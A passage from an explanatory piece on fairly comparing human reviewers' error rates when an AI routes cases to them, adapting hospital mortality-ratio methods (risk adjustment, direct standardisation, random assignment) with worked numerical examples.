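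Here p is the chance of an error, log is the natural logarithm, each x is a difficulty factor, and each b is a number chosen to best fit the past decisions. Suppose there is one factor, x, which is 0 for an easier case and 1 for a harder one. If the average reviewer errs on 4% of easier cases and 20% of harder ones, then b₀ is −3.18 and b₁ is 1.79. The odds of an error are 1 to 24 on an easier case and 1 to 4 on a harder one. b₁ is 1.79 because the odds are six times as high on the harder case, and the logarithm of 6 is 1.79.

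Now suppose reviewers A and B each decide 1,000 cases. A gets mostly harder ones and B mostly easier ones.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Easier cases | 200 | 800 |
| Harder cases | 800 | 200 |
| Errors expected on easier cases (4%) | 8 | 32 |
| Errors expected on harder cases (20%) | 160 | 40 |
| Total errors expected | 168 | 72 |
| Errors made | 151 | 79 |
| Raw error rate | 15.1% | 7.9% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.90 | 1.10 |

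A's raw error rate is almost twice B's. But A made 17 fewer errors than an average reviewer would have made on the same cases, and B made 7 more.

It is usually better to do the calculation separately for misses among the true problems and for false alarms among the harmless cases, because the same factor can affect the two in opposite ways. In the American mammograms discussed earlier, radiologists missed a smaller share of the cancers when the routing score was high, but wrongly flagged a larger share of the healthy cases. A single model of all errors would blend these two patterns.

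The model also has to account for who decided each case, because organisations often give the hardest cases to their best people. Suppose that in a team of 20, two specialists err on 10% of harder cases and the other 18 people err on 20%. If the specialists handle 90% of the harder cases, the overall error rate on those cases is 11%. A model that ignored who decided them would predict an 11% error rate for everyone, and the other 18 would appear to make almost twice as many errors as expected on harder cases. For hospitals, Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, a report for the US Medicare programme, recommend a model that accounts for differences between hospitals while estimating the effect of each patient factor, and then predicts deaths for a typical hospital. The equivalent for reviewers is to include a term for each person when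 fitting the model, and then predict errors for a typical person.

In a small team, a reviewer's own errors also strongly affect the standard. If two people handle all the cases, each supplies about half the data. Normand and Shahian describe a remedy in which the analyst leaves out one hospital at a time, fits the model to the others and predicts the deaths at the one left out. An organisation can do the same with reviewers.

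A more elaborate model is not always worth the trouble. Goodacre, Wilson and colleagues (2012), in *Derivation and validation of a risk adjustment model*, predicted deaths within seven days of an emergency admission. They measured accuracy by how often the model gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. Age and diagnosis alone achieved 80%, and adding cancer, vital signs and blood tests raised this to 90%. Adjustment markedly changed the ranking of the nine hospitals they compared, but the choice of model version mattered much less.

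### Choosing the difficulty factors

Ash and colleagues sort possible factors into three groups, which carry over to reviewers as follows.

| Kind of factor | Examples | Use it to predict errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the reviewer opens the case | Routing score and model version, language, type of content, image quality, whether the case is an appeal | Yes |
| Arises after the reviewer opens the case | Time taken, the reviewer's notes, their stated confidence, the category they choose, a request for a second opinion | Never |
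| Describes the reviewer or their workplace | Experience, training, office | No, if the standard is the whole team |

Anything that happens after the reviewer opens a case may depend on how well they work. Normand and Shahian give the example of pneumonia after surgery. It predicts death, but poor care can cause it, so including it in the model would excuse the hospitals that caused the most pneumonia.

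Including time taken in the model causes the same problem. Suppose the team errs on 20% of decisions made in a hurry and 5% of the rest, and the average reviewer hurries one decision in ten. An average reviewer would make 65 errors on 1,000 cases. A careless reviewer who hurries 900 of them would make 185 errors, for a ratio of 2.85. But if the model includes time taken, it predicts 185 errors for the careless reviewer, 180 on the hurried cases and 5 on the others, so the ratio falls to the average of 1.

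The reviewer's notes are also a poor basis for estimating expected errors, because a reviewer who writes "borderline" on many cases would raise their own expected number of errors, whether or not the cases were borderline.

It isn't always obvious when a factor was fixed. Goodacre and colleagues used the first recorded vital signs where possible, ideally from the ambulance, before the hospital had much chance to affect them. But the diagnosis codes in their model came from hospital clerks, usually about two months later. Similarly, a field labelled "type of violation" in moderation records might hold the AI's original guess or the reviewer's final answer, and only the original guess is safe to use.

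Including traits of the reviewer in the model causes a different problem. If the model predicts more errors for beginners, a beginner with a ratio of 1 is typical of beginners but may still be worse than most of the team. That comparison can be useful in training, but it hides how much inexperience affects the people whose posts or scans are being judged.

Some factors are fixed in advance, but whether to adjust for them is still a policy decision. If the whole team often misjudges posts in a certain dialect, adjusting for dialect treats those errors as normal, while not adjusting penalises the reviewers who get most of these posts. Similarly, Normand and Shahian argue against adjusting hospital death rates for race because doing so could hide poor care at hospitals that lack translators.

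### Why the ratios do not rank reviewers

The ratios of 0.90 and 1.10 each compare one person with an average reviewer on that person's own cases, so they don't show that A is better than B.

Suppose two reviewers both err on 8% of easier cases and 18% of harder ones. The one with A's caseload would make 160 errors against an expected 168, a ratio of 0.95. The one with B's caseload would make 100 against an expected 72, a ratio of 1.39. The first would look slightly better than average and the second much worse, although they are equally accurate on cases of the same difficulty.

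This happens because A and B are both twice as likely as average to err on easier cases but a little less likely to err on harder ones. The overall ratio is an average of 2.0 and 0.9, weighted by the expected number of errors of each kind. In A's caseload, 95% of the expected errors are on harder cases, so the ratio is close to 0.9. In B's caseload, 44% are on easier cases, so the ratio is higher.

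Whichever of A and B has the lower ratio could even have the higher error rate on both kinds of case, because their totals of 151 and 79 errors could come from very different error rates on each kind.

| | A: easier | A: harder | B: easier | B: harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible record 1 | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 144 of 800 (18.0%) | 35 of 800 (4.4%) | 44 of 200 (22.0%) |
| Possible record 2 | 20 of 200 (10.0%) | 131 of 800 (16.4%) | 47 of 800 (5.9%) | 32 of 200 (16.0%) |

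A is better on both kinds of case in the first record, and B is better on both in the second. The ratios are still 0.90 and 1.10 in both records.

The problem remains if we use the difference between observed and expected rates instead of their ratio. Varewyck, Goetghebeur and colleagues (2014), in *On shrinkage and model extrapolation in the evaluation of clinical center performance*, give an example of two medical centres with identical death rates for each kind of patient but different mixes of patients. The first centre looks better by the ratio (0.84 against 0.93), but the second looks better by the difference (−0.63 percentage points against −0.37).

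How much this matters in practice depends on how different the caseloads are. In *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013) constructed an extreme case in which two hospitals had the same death rate as each other for urgent patients, and the same for non-urgent patients, but got ratios of 1.36 and 0.61. They also examined 61 Dutch hospitals, where between 38% and 76% of admissions were urgent. Recalculating every hospital's ratio as if it had the average share of urgent patients changed the ratios by between −2.6% and 5.5%. No hospital moved into or out of the groups that were significantly better or worse than expected.

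That is reassuring for hospitals with broadly similar patients, but caseloads can differ far more between reviewers who specialise or who work on different sides of a routing cut-off. Ash and colleagues consider it invalid to compare two hospitals' ratios unless their patients' risks nearly match, and the same condition is sensible for reviewers.

### Putting everyone on the same caseload

The observed-to-expected ratio is a form of indirect standardisation, which applies average error rates to each person's own caseload. Direct standardisation instead applies each person's own error rates to one common caseload, to estimate how many errors each person would make if they all had the same cases. Susmann, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Doubly Robust Nonparametric Efficient Estimation for Provider Evaluation* that health care providers can be compared directly this way, because every result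 refers to the same population.

Suppose the common caseload has 500 easier and 500 harder cases. The two equally good reviewers would each make 40 errors on the easier cases and 90 on the harder ones, so both get an error rate of 13%, compared with 12% for an average reviewer. The method also ranks the better reviewer first under both possible records: A's rate is 10.8% and B's is 13.2% under the first, while A's is 13.2% and B's is 10.9% under the second.

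Two people with the same error rates on each kind of case will get the same score, but the choice of common caseload can change how people with different strengths rank. The reviewer who errs on 8% of easier cases and 18% of harder ones is worse than average on an even mix. If four-fifths of the common caseload were harder cases, the same reviewer would err on 16% of it, slightly less than the average reviewer's 16.8%. The organisation should therefore choose the common caseload before looking at anyone's results. All the cases routed to the team over the period are a natural choice. The separate error rates are more useful than any overall score when a manager is deciding who should get a given kind of case.

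Direct standardisation needs more data than the ratio. An organisation can calculate the ratio from a person's total errors and a model based on the whole team. To apply a person's own error rates to a common caseload, it needs enough checked decisions by that person on each kind of case. B saw only 200 harder cases, and these have to represent the 500 in the common caseload. One extra error on a harder case raises B's standardised rate by 0.25 percentage points, four times as much as an extra error on an easier case. If a supervisor has checked only ten of a reviewer's decisions on some kind of case, the reviewer's error rate for that kind will mostly reflect chance.

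The problem grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten languages, six types of content and five ranges of routing score make 300 combinations, and most reviewers will have no cases in many of them. In *Direct risk standardisation*, Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013) studied about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals and found that every hospital had some combinations of factors with no patients.

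Their solution is to group cases by predicted risk instead. For reviewers, the logistic model would give every case a predicted chance of error, and the analyst would sort all the team's cases into about ten bands from easiest to hardest. The analyst would then calculate each person's actual error rate in each band and average these rates, weighting each band by its share of the team's cases. Nicholl and colleagues recommend setting the bands so that each contains about the same number of the whole group's errors, which avoids bands with no errors to compare. In the hospital data, ten bands produced almost the same ranking as 25.

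Banding loses some information. A blurred scan and a clear scan of an unusual tumour could have the same predicted chance of error, and a reviewer who is good at one may be poor at the other. Two reviewers with identical error rates on each kind of scan could get different results if their bands contained different mixes of the two. Nicholl and colleagues also warn that the choice of risk model is probably more important than the method of standardisation, so neither method can correct for a source of difficulty that the model leaves out.

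### When caseloads do not overlap

Both methods depend on different people having judged similar cases. If a reviewer never sees a certain kind of case, there is no evidence of how well they would judge it.

Leaving out a missing kind of case can give a badly wrong result. In an example by Nicholl and colleagues, one hospital is 20% worse than another for both adults and elderly people, but admits no children, who make up a quarter of the common population. If the calculation skips the children, the worse hospital appears to have 12 deaths per 100 admissions against the other's 15, so it looks 20% better. Rescaling the remaining groups' shares to add up to 100% changes the 12 to 16, which makes the hospital look about 7% worse instead of 20%.

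A statistical model usually fills such a gap by extrapolating, or extending a pattern from cases it has data on to cases it does not. Varewyck and colleagues consider two medical centres, one with only patients over 60 and the other with only younger patients. A model can predict how each centre would treat the other's patients, but the prediction depends on the assumed effect of age, and the stated margin of error may not reflect how uncertain that assumption is.

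Suppose one reviewer gets all the posts in a certain language and errs on 30 out of 100. If language is one of the model's factors, its only evidence on those posts is this reviewer's own record. It will predict 30 errors, and the ratio will be 1 whether the posts were difficult or the reviewer was poor. If language is not a factor, the model will base its prediction on posts in other languages. It might predict 12 errors, giving a ratio of 2.5, which counts any extra difficulty against the reviewer. Neither ratio can separate the reviewer's skill from the difficulty of the language, so someone else has to judge some of the same posts, or similar ones.

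When the AI settles the cases below the cut-off, nobody on the team has a recorded judgment of them. A model fitted to the remaining cases can still predict an error rate for the missing ones. But in the mammograms, radiologists had missed a much larger share of the cancers below the cut-off than above it, and a model fitted only to the cases above it would have had no data on the size of that difference.

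The simplest way to check for overlap before comparing reviewers is to count how many checked cases each one has in each band of difficulty. Ash and colleagues suggest showing the spread of patient risk at each hospital next to the national spread, and a similar chart would work for reviewers. *Hospital Quality Risk Standardization via Approximate Balancing Weights* (2020) looks at the weights that make one hospital's patients resemble a common population. In the example of A and B, each of B's harder cases counts as 2.5 cases. If B had seen only five of them, each would count as 100, and a single decision could change the result by ten percentage points or more.

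Where the overlap is poor, the organisation should compare people only on the kinds of case they have all judged, and say which kinds the comparison leaves out. The same approach works for comparing one reviewer before and after routing was introduced. The organisation can run the current routing model on the older cases, keep only those the model would have sent to a person, and then adjust for any remaining differences in difficulty.

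## Where risk adjustment goes wrong

Risk adjustment can mislead even when reviewers' caseloads overlap and the arithmetic is right. The adjustment model may leave out something that makes cases hard, a difficulty factor may mean different things in different places, or the outcome may depend too little on the people being evaluated. All of these problems have arisen in medicine, and using an AI's routing score to measure difficulty adds to them.

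### Difficulty that the model leaves out

A reviewer with an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.2 may be less skilled than average, or the cases may have been harder in a way the model did not adjust for. The case-mix fallacy is to attribute the whole gap between errors made and errors expected to skill. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* (Lilford and Pronovost, 2010) points out that a model can adjust only for factors that someone has identified and measured accurately.

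Much of the variation in English hospitals' death rates can remain unexplained after risk adjustment. In *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios*, Bottle, Jarman and Aylin (2011) drew limits that should contain 99.8% of hospitals if they differed only by chance. In 2008–9, 59 of 149 hospitals fell outside those limits, when fewer than one would be expected to by chance. Bottle and colleagues support the use of these ratios, but they accept that one can't tell from this pattern how much of the extra variation came from the quality of care.

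Imperfect adjustment is often better than none, as its defenders usually argue, but not always. *Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies* tested four methods of adjustment on non-randomised treatment comparisons, and none adequately removed the bias. Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009) report in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* that the study's unadjusted results were, on average, closer to those of randomised trials than its adjusted results were.

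A routing score is often a coarse measure of difficulty, though it is convenient because every case already has one. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026), an AI system gave each of 551 medical cases a confidence score from 0 to 1. More than 60% of the cases got either 1.0 or 0.95. A risk-adjustment model based on that score would treat most of the caseload as almost equally difficult.

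Differences in difficulty among posts with the same score then look like differences in reviewers' skill. Suppose reviewers err on 5% of the text posts in such a group and 10% of the videos, and the team gets equal numbers of each. The model predicts a 7.5% error rate for both. A typical reviewer who gets only videos has a ratio of actual to predicted errors of 1.33, and an equally good colleague who gets only text has a ratio of 0.67.

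### The same label with different meanings

Adding a factor to the model can also make a fair comparison unfair. Risk adjustment assumes that a factor such as "emergency admission" raises risk by the same amount everywhere. Nicholl warned that when this assumption is false, adjustment can increase the bias it is meant to remove. Wrongly making this assumption is known as the constant risk fallacy.

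Mohammed and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary hospitals. Each admits 7,000 patients with the same mix of illnesses, gives equally good care and has 1,500 deaths. One hospital records all its patients' other illnesses, while the other records only some of them, so its patients look healthier than they are. The model predicts 1,500 deaths at the hospital with full records and 743 at the other. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths is usually multiplied by 100, so they score 100 and 202.

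The researchers then looked for the problem in real data from about 286,000 admissions to four hospitals in the English West Midlands between 2005 and 2007. The hospitals' published ratios ranged from 88 to about 140. The method behind them, developed by the Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College London, was the basis of national league tables. For each factor in the method, the researchers tested whether its link with death differed between hospitals, which is called an interaction.

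Sex and social deprivation passed the test, and age had only a tiny interaction. Emergency admission had very large interactions. Depending on the hospital and year, being an emergency patient raised the odds of death by 38% to 355% more than the national model allowed for. The Charlson index, a score from 0 to 6 for a patient's other illnesses, also had interactions. From the lowest score to the highest, the odds of death rose by 50% more than the model allowed for at one hospital and by 39% less at another.

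Two of these interactions had plausible causes that had nothing to do with the quality of care:

- **Record-keeping.** The hospital with the lowest ratio recorded the most other illnesses, but its raw death rate, length of stay and share of emergencies gave no sign that its patients were sicker. As all four hospitals began recording more diagnoses, the interaction shrank, and in the last period it was no longer significant.
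- **Admission practice.** Between 10.4% and 20.4% of emergency patients went home the same day or died that day, depending on the hospital and year. Their death rate was 46 per 1,000, against 107 per 1,000 for emergency patients who stayed longer. A hospital that admits many mild cases as emergencies gets credit for treating dangerous ones.

Four hospitals are a small sample, but records are inconsistent elsewhere too. *Incidence and Variation of Discrepancies in Recording Chronic Conditions* found that Australian hospitals differed in how fully they recorded long-term illnesses. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* raises the same doubt about readmission, because hospitals may differ in whom they readmit.

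Aylin, Bottle and Jarman of the Dr Foster Unit replied within weeks in *Monitoring mortality* (2009). They agreed that poor coding affects the ratios, but argued that the size of the effect is what matters. They called the example of the two imaginary hospitals extreme and artificial, and recalculated real hospitals' ratios with and without the adjustment for other illnesses.

The same three researchers, Jarman, Aylin and Bottle, later published a wider set of tests in *Hospital standardized mortality ratios*. They varied the method, for example by dropping the adjustment for other illnesses or leaving out emergency patients who went home the same day. The new ratios all had a correlation above 0.8 with the originals. Leaving out the same-day patients made the least difference, which weakens one of Mohammed and colleagues' two explanations. But hospitals' ratios often changed by up to 10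 points, and a significant minority of hospitals could move into or out of the group with unusual death rates.

They also argued that small errors matter little if a ratio is used only as a prompt to look more closely. In an online comment on *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios* (2011), they wrote that for this purpose it is "immaterial" whether a hospital's ratio is 118 or 122.

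This is a good defence of using the ratios as a rough screen of many hospitals, but a weaker defence of using them to judge one. Likewise, a reviewer whose adjusted score is badly wrong isn't helped if the team's scores are mostly sound. Even one hospital's trend can mislead. At Mid Staffordshire, one of the four hospitals in the original study, the ratio began to fall from a peak of 138 in 2006 while the raw death rate rose slightly. Bottle and colleagues attribute part of this to coding. The patients' average score for other illnesses rose from 2.8 to 4.7 in two years, which raised the number of expected deaths.

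### Two equally hard queues

The same thing can happen with an AI's labels. Suppose two queues each contain 1,000 cases, of which 300 are truly hard. Reviewers in both queues err on 20% of the truly hard cases and 5% of the rest. In queue 1, the AI labels exactly the 300 truly hard cases as hard. In queue 2, it labels the 300 truly hard cases and 300 ordinary ones as hard, perhaps because the posts are in a language it handles less well.

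| | Queue 1 | Queue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 95 | 95 |
| Cases the AI labels hard | 300 | 600 |
| Errors on cases labelled hard | 60 (20%) | 75 (12.5%) |
| Errors on other cases | 35 (5%) | 20 (5%) |
| Errors expected | 80 | 110 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.19 | 0.86 |

The expected errors come from pooling the two queues. Reviewers made 135 errors on the 900 cases labelled hard (15%) and 55 on the other 1,100 (5%). Those rates give 45 + 35 = 80 expected errors for queue 1 and 90 + 20 = 110 for queue 2. The raw error rates were equal and correct, but adjustment makes the reviewers in queue 1 look much worse than those in queue 2.

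The refinements described earlier don't solve this. Direct standardisation, using the two queues' combined cases as the common caseload, gives error rates of 11.8% for queue 1 and 8.4% for queue 2. Adding a term for each queue to the logistic model leaves a similar gap. Both methods assume that "hard" means the same thing in each queue.

A label's meaning can also change over time. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three AI systems that write medical notes, in which another AI judged whether possible errors were real. Changing only that AI's instructions raised the share it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If a change to a platform's routing instructions in June shifted its labels this much, a reviewer's adjusted scores for May and July would not be comparable.

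### When the outcome says little about the person

Even a perfect measure of difficulty would be of little use if the people under review had little influence on the outcome. Most patients who die in hospital would have died whatever the staff did. Lilford and Pronovost put preventable deaths at about one in 20. They conclude that comparing all deaths is a poor way to find differences in the preventable ones, because the signal is weak and there is much noise.

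Statisticians have modelled how much this limits the ratios. They combined English data on overall death rates and risk adjustment with estimates of preventable deaths from studies in other countries:

- About 6% of hospital deaths are preventable.
- Preventable death rates differ between hospitals with a standard deviation, a measure of spread, equal to 40% of their average. Since only 6% of deaths are preventable, this is 2.4% of the average overall death rate.
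- Overall death rates have a standard deviation equal to 20% of their average. Risk adjustment explains 80% of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. That leaves a standard deviation of 20% × √0.2, or 8.9%.

Preventable deaths can then account for at most (2.4 ÷ 8.9)², or about 7%, of the remaining variance, and a slightly different assumption raises this to 8%. If an inspector investigated the 2.5% of hospitals with the highest ratios, at most 9% of them would truly be among the worst 2.5% for preventable deaths. The inspector would also miss at least 10 of every 11 of the worst hospitals.

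The result depends heavily on the share of deaths that are preventable. If that share were 15% instead of 6%, up to 30% of the warnings could be correct. At 6%, for 30% of the warnings to be correct, hospitals would have to differ by an implausible amount, with the worst in a typical group of 20 having a preventable death rate more than 15 times that of the best.

Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, tested whether mortality ratios reflect avoidable deaths. Doctors examined the records of 100 deaths at each of 34 English hospital trusts and judged that 3.6% of the deaths had probably been avoidable. Where a trust's mortality ratio was 10 points higher, the avoidable share was only 0.3 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctors agreed only moderately about which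 deaths were avoidable, so their judgments were a rough standard, but even the upper end of the study's margin of error was only 0.7 percentage points.

Newspapers nevertheless used the ratios to count victims. Spiegelhalter (2013) recalls reports that "13,000 died needlessly" at 14 English trusts. The official review of those trusts gave no such number and called this use of the ratios "academically reckless".

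A few confirmed warnings don't show how many bad hospitals the ratio missed. Defenders point to Mid Staffordshire, where a high ratio helped prompt an investigation that found poor care. But Lilford and Pronovost argue that other hospitals might have looked just as bad under equal scrutiny. Mohammed, Lilford and colleagues (2013), in *The findings of the Mid-Staffordshire Inquiry*, add that hospitals with acceptable ratios don't get that scrutiny. The same verification bias arises when a supervisor checks a reviewer's flags more often than their passes.

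Reviewers are usually scored on wrong decisions, which they control more directly than doctors control the deaths used to score hospitals. Lilford and Pronovost similarly recommend judging medical care by whether staff followed good practice. But some decisions counted as wrong are still unavoidable, because the case lacked information or the reference answer was wrong.

Applying the hospital calculation to reviewers shows how much the share of avoidable errors matters. Suppose reviewers' raw error rates have a standard deviation of 20% of their average, and adjustment explains half the variance, reducing the standard deviation to 14%. Suppose also that the rates of avoidable errors, meaning those a competent colleague would not have made, have a standard deviation of 40% of their own average. If 30% of errors are avoidable, they can account for up to 72% of the remaining variance. If only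 10% are avoidable, they can account for no more than 8%, and the adjusted scores are about as uninformative as the hospital ratios. Routing moves the avoidable share towards 10% when it removes the clear cases and leaves those on which even experts disagree.

The choice of outcome matters too. Judging a moderation team by the number of harmful posts still on the platform is much like judging a hospital by deaths, since many of those posts never reached the team.

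### When the AI rates the difficulty of checking its own work

A hospital supplies the records used to calculate its own expected death rate. Similarly, in AI oversight, the AI being checked often supplies the measure of how hard the overseers' job is. If that measure comes from the AI's confidence, its worst mistakes can be rated as the easiest cases because the AI was confident in them.

Suppose reviewers A and B each check 1,000 verdicts that the AI gave with high confidence. All the verdicts A checks are correct, but B's include 50 harmful posts that the AI approved because they use a coded phrase it classifies as harmless. Both reviewers err on 2% of ordinary cases, and both would miss 40% of the coded posts.

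Reviewer A makes 20 errors and reviewer B makes 39 (19 on ordinary cases and 20 on coded posts). The AI was equally confident about all 2,000 cases, so the model predicts 29.5 errors for each reviewer. A's ratio of actual to predicted errors is 0.68 and B's is 1.32, even though B caught 30 of the AI's mistakes and A had none to catch.

If the AI sends people only the cases it is unsure about, neither reviewer would see the coded posts. As Abou Mrad and colleagues point out, an AI judge can't refer failures it doesn't recognise. People see these cases through random checks, appeals or rules that send them every high-stakes decision. Reviewing such cases may be the most valuable part of an overseer's work, and a confidence score is least reliable as a measure of their difficulty.

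The AI's overconfidence does not harm the risk adjustment if it is consistent. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that overconfidence tends to grow with difficulty because accuracy falls as a task gets harder and confidence may not fall as fast. But the analyst fits the risk model to reviewers' actual errors. If reviewers err on 10% of the cases where the AI reports 95% confidence, the model will predict a 10% error rate for those cases. The adjustment goes wrong when cases with the same confidence score are much harder in one caseload than in another.

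*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) provides evidence that AI difficulty ratings have this weakness. Language models rated the difficulty of graduate economics problems and answered them in separate sessions. The ratings were a poor guide to which problems the models would get right. Adding a red herring reduced accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, with the largest drop on problems the models had rated easy.

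People and AI also struggle with different things. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared how people and 17 language models rated 1,600 news summaries. Each summary got four ratings, including one for coherence and one for consistency with the original article. The researchers counted a rating task as hard for people, or for the models, if their scores were far from what the summary's overall quality and each rater's usual strictness would predict.

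Across the 6,400 combinations of summary and quality, the correlation between what was hard for people and what was hard for the models was only 0.145. Judging consistency was hard for the models in 75% of cases and for people in 51%, while judging coherence was hard for the models in 35% and for people in 57%. A risk model that took its difficulty ratings from these AIs would therefore be too lenient on people judging consistency and too harsh on people judging coherence. The study used fairly small models and measured scatter in ratings rather than errors, so the mismatch may differ elsewhere, but it remained when the analysis included only the larger models and the expert human raters.

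A second AI is not necessarily an independent check. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked models to predict how hard exam questions would be for students. The models tended to underestimate the difficulty, and they agreed with each other more than with the students' results. Larger models were not reliably more accurate.

A miss on a case the AI found easy is not always excusable. Some of the AI's confident mistakes are obvious to people, while others mislead people too, as with the skin images on which both the neural networks and the dermatologists did badly. The routing score can't be used to tell these two kinds of mistake apart.

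### Testing the difficulty measure

Before adjusting for a factor, an organisation can ask whether the same case would have been given a different value elsewhere, a test that Mohammed and colleagues suggest for hospitals. A patient's age would not change, but the record of their other illnesses might. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* gives the example of two identical unconscious stroke patients, one recorded as a stroke and the other as a faint. It uses blood test results instead, because they don't depend on how someone labels the case. For reviewers, the length of a post or the resolution of an image is safer in this respect than an AI's "hard" label, although it may be a weaker measure of difficulty.

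**Interactions by queue.** The analyst can test whether a label has the same meaning in each queue by adding an extra term to the logistic model:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × hard + b₂ × queue + b₃ × hard × queue

Here "hard" is 1 for cases the AI labels hard and 0 for the rest, and "queue" is 1 for queue 2 and 0 for queue 1. If the label multiplies the odds of an error by the same amount in both queues, b₃ is close to 0. In the two-queue example, it multiplies the odds by 4.75 in queue 1 and by 2.71 in queue 2, so b₃ is −0.56.

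Even this difference would be easy to miss, because with all 2,000 cases checked, chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in ten. The test also fails if the AI overrates the difficulty of every case in a queue by the same amount. The link between score and errors then keeps the same slope, and the reviewers in that queue look better than they are. A large interaction could arise because the label means something different in queue 2, or because the reviewers there are unusually good at hard cases. Mohammed and colleagues know of no statistical method for separating such explanations, and recommend "detective work" like their own. A platform could check whether the difference changes when it updates the routing model but keeps the same reviewers.

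**Calibration by reviewer and language.** The analyst can group cases by their predicted chance of error, then compare predicted and actual error rates for each reviewer and each language. In the two-queue example, the model predicts a 15% error rate on cases labelled hard, but the actual rate is 20% in one queue and 12.5% in the other. If several reviewers work in a language and all of them make more errors than predicted, the difficulty measure is a more likely cause than any one reviewer's skill. If only one of them does, that reviewer's skill is the more likely cause.

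This comparison can make a weakness shared by the whole team, such as poor training in a dialect, look like difficulty in the cases. It also doesn't help when one person handles all the cases in a language, and it requires reference answers that don't come from the AI.

**Difficulty ratings made independently of the AI.** *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) measures a problem's difficulty as the share of a reference group that gets it wrong, and stresses that the result depends on who is in the group. The reference group for reviewers should be people with similar training and the right language skills. They should judge a random sample of cases from every queue, including those the AI found easy, without seeing the AI's score or verdict, because seeing either could distort the result. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly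 halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

Independent ratings are expensive, so the samples will usually be small and may miss rare cases that are harder than they look. If 1% of the cases the AI rates easy contain a coded phrase, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none. The raters may also share the reviewers' blind spots, or disagree about the right answer. And if the cases were not randomly assigned, one reviewer may have a harder caseload than another in the same queue, which a sample can miss even if it correctly shows that two queues are equally hard on average.

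## Assigning and planting cases so that reviewers can be compared

If software assigns cases at random, one reviewer in a queue gets a harder caseload than another only by chance. This deals with selection before the work starts, instead of correcting for it afterwards. But an organisation needs other designs to learn about the cases the AI settles alone, to compare specialists whose work never overlaps, or to assess reviewers when real problems are so rare that a reviewer hardly ever sees one.

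### Random assignment within a queue

The software assigns each new case to a random reviewer who is on shift and qualified for the queue. Over many cases, reviewers' caseloads become similar in everything that affects difficulty, including factors nobody has thought to measure, which no risk-adjustment model can account for. Flawed difficulty labels also do much less harm, because the flaws affect all of the queue's reviewers in the same way.

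David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu studied how American radiologists diagnose pneumonia. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* summarises their work on 5.5 million chest X-rays from Veterans Health Administration emergency departments. At each location and time, patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random, so differences between those radiologists' results were unlikely to come from their patients. Skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases, according to SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows.

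The comparison holds only among reviewers who draw from the same pool. If harder posts arrive at night, random assignment within each shift doesn't make a night reviewer comparable with a day reviewer, so a manager should compare each reviewer with colleagues on the same shift. Reviewers who work both shifts can link the two groups, much as the shared cases described below do.

To check that the assignment is random, an analyst can compare the caseloads on facts recorded before anyone opened the cases, such as the routing score or the type of content. Suppose 30% of the posts in a queue are videos and each of 20 reviewers gets 500 posts. If the assignment is random, videos should make up between 26% and 34% of the posts for about 19 of the 20 reviewers. One reviewer outside that range is normal, but if five are outside it, something is interfering with the assignment. A common reason is that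 reviewers can skip cases or hand them back. The organisation should log every such case, and be wary of comparing two reviewers if one hands back far more than the other.

Random assignment is fair to reviewers, but it can be unfair to the people whose cases they judge. *Optimizing Peer Grading* (2025), a review of research on students grading each other's work, notes that random assignment may give some submissions more than their share of poor graders. One system it covers sorted graders into pools of high, medium and low skill and gave every submission one grader from each pool. This protects the students, and graders within a pool remain comparable if the system draws them at random. However, every submission needs three graders.

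A compromise is to randomise only part of the work. A platform could send 90% of its cases to whoever is best suited to them, assign the other 10% at random among all qualified reviewers, and compare reviewers only on the random part. A reviewer who makes 3,000 decisions a month would have 300 for the comparison. If a mistake on a randomly assigned case would do serious harm, a specialist can decide the case too, so that the specialist's decision takes effect and the other reviewer's answer is only recorded.

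Specialists are harder to compare. If three members of a team read Portuguese, the software can assign the Portuguese posts among them at random, which shows how they compare with each other. Giving them a random share of the English queue as well would show how they compare with the rest of the team on English posts, but not whether all three are poor at judging Portuguese ones. If only one person reads the language, random assignment is impossible, and the organisation has to pay an outside speaker to judge some of the same posts.

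### Sending people some of the routine cases

Randomising within the human queue leaves out every case the AI decides by itself. To learn how reviewers would judge those cases, the organisation can mix a small random share of them, unmarked, into the reviewers' ordinary work. It would then have human decisions across the whole range of routing scores, and could use the inverse probability weights described earlier to estimate what each measure would be without routing. The sample also reveals some of the AI's confident mistakes.

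In Bernstein and colleagues' study, the machine would have settled 85,220 mammograms at the cut-off of 0.20, and 223 of those showed cancer. Sending radiologists a random 2% of the 85,220 would add 1,704 readings, about 6% more work. Nearly all of those women would be healthy, so the sample would measure the team's false-alarm rate on routine cases to within about 1.2 percentage points. But it would contain only four or five cancers, about half a cancer per radiologist in a team of ten, so it would provide almost no information about which of them miss cancers in routine cases.

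Sampling more heavily near the cut-off helps a little. About three-quarters of the 223 cancers had scores between 0.05 and 0.20, and drawing all 1,704 readings from that band would find six or seven cancers. But the sample would then include no cases with the lowest scores, so it is better to give every case some chance of selection and use the weights.

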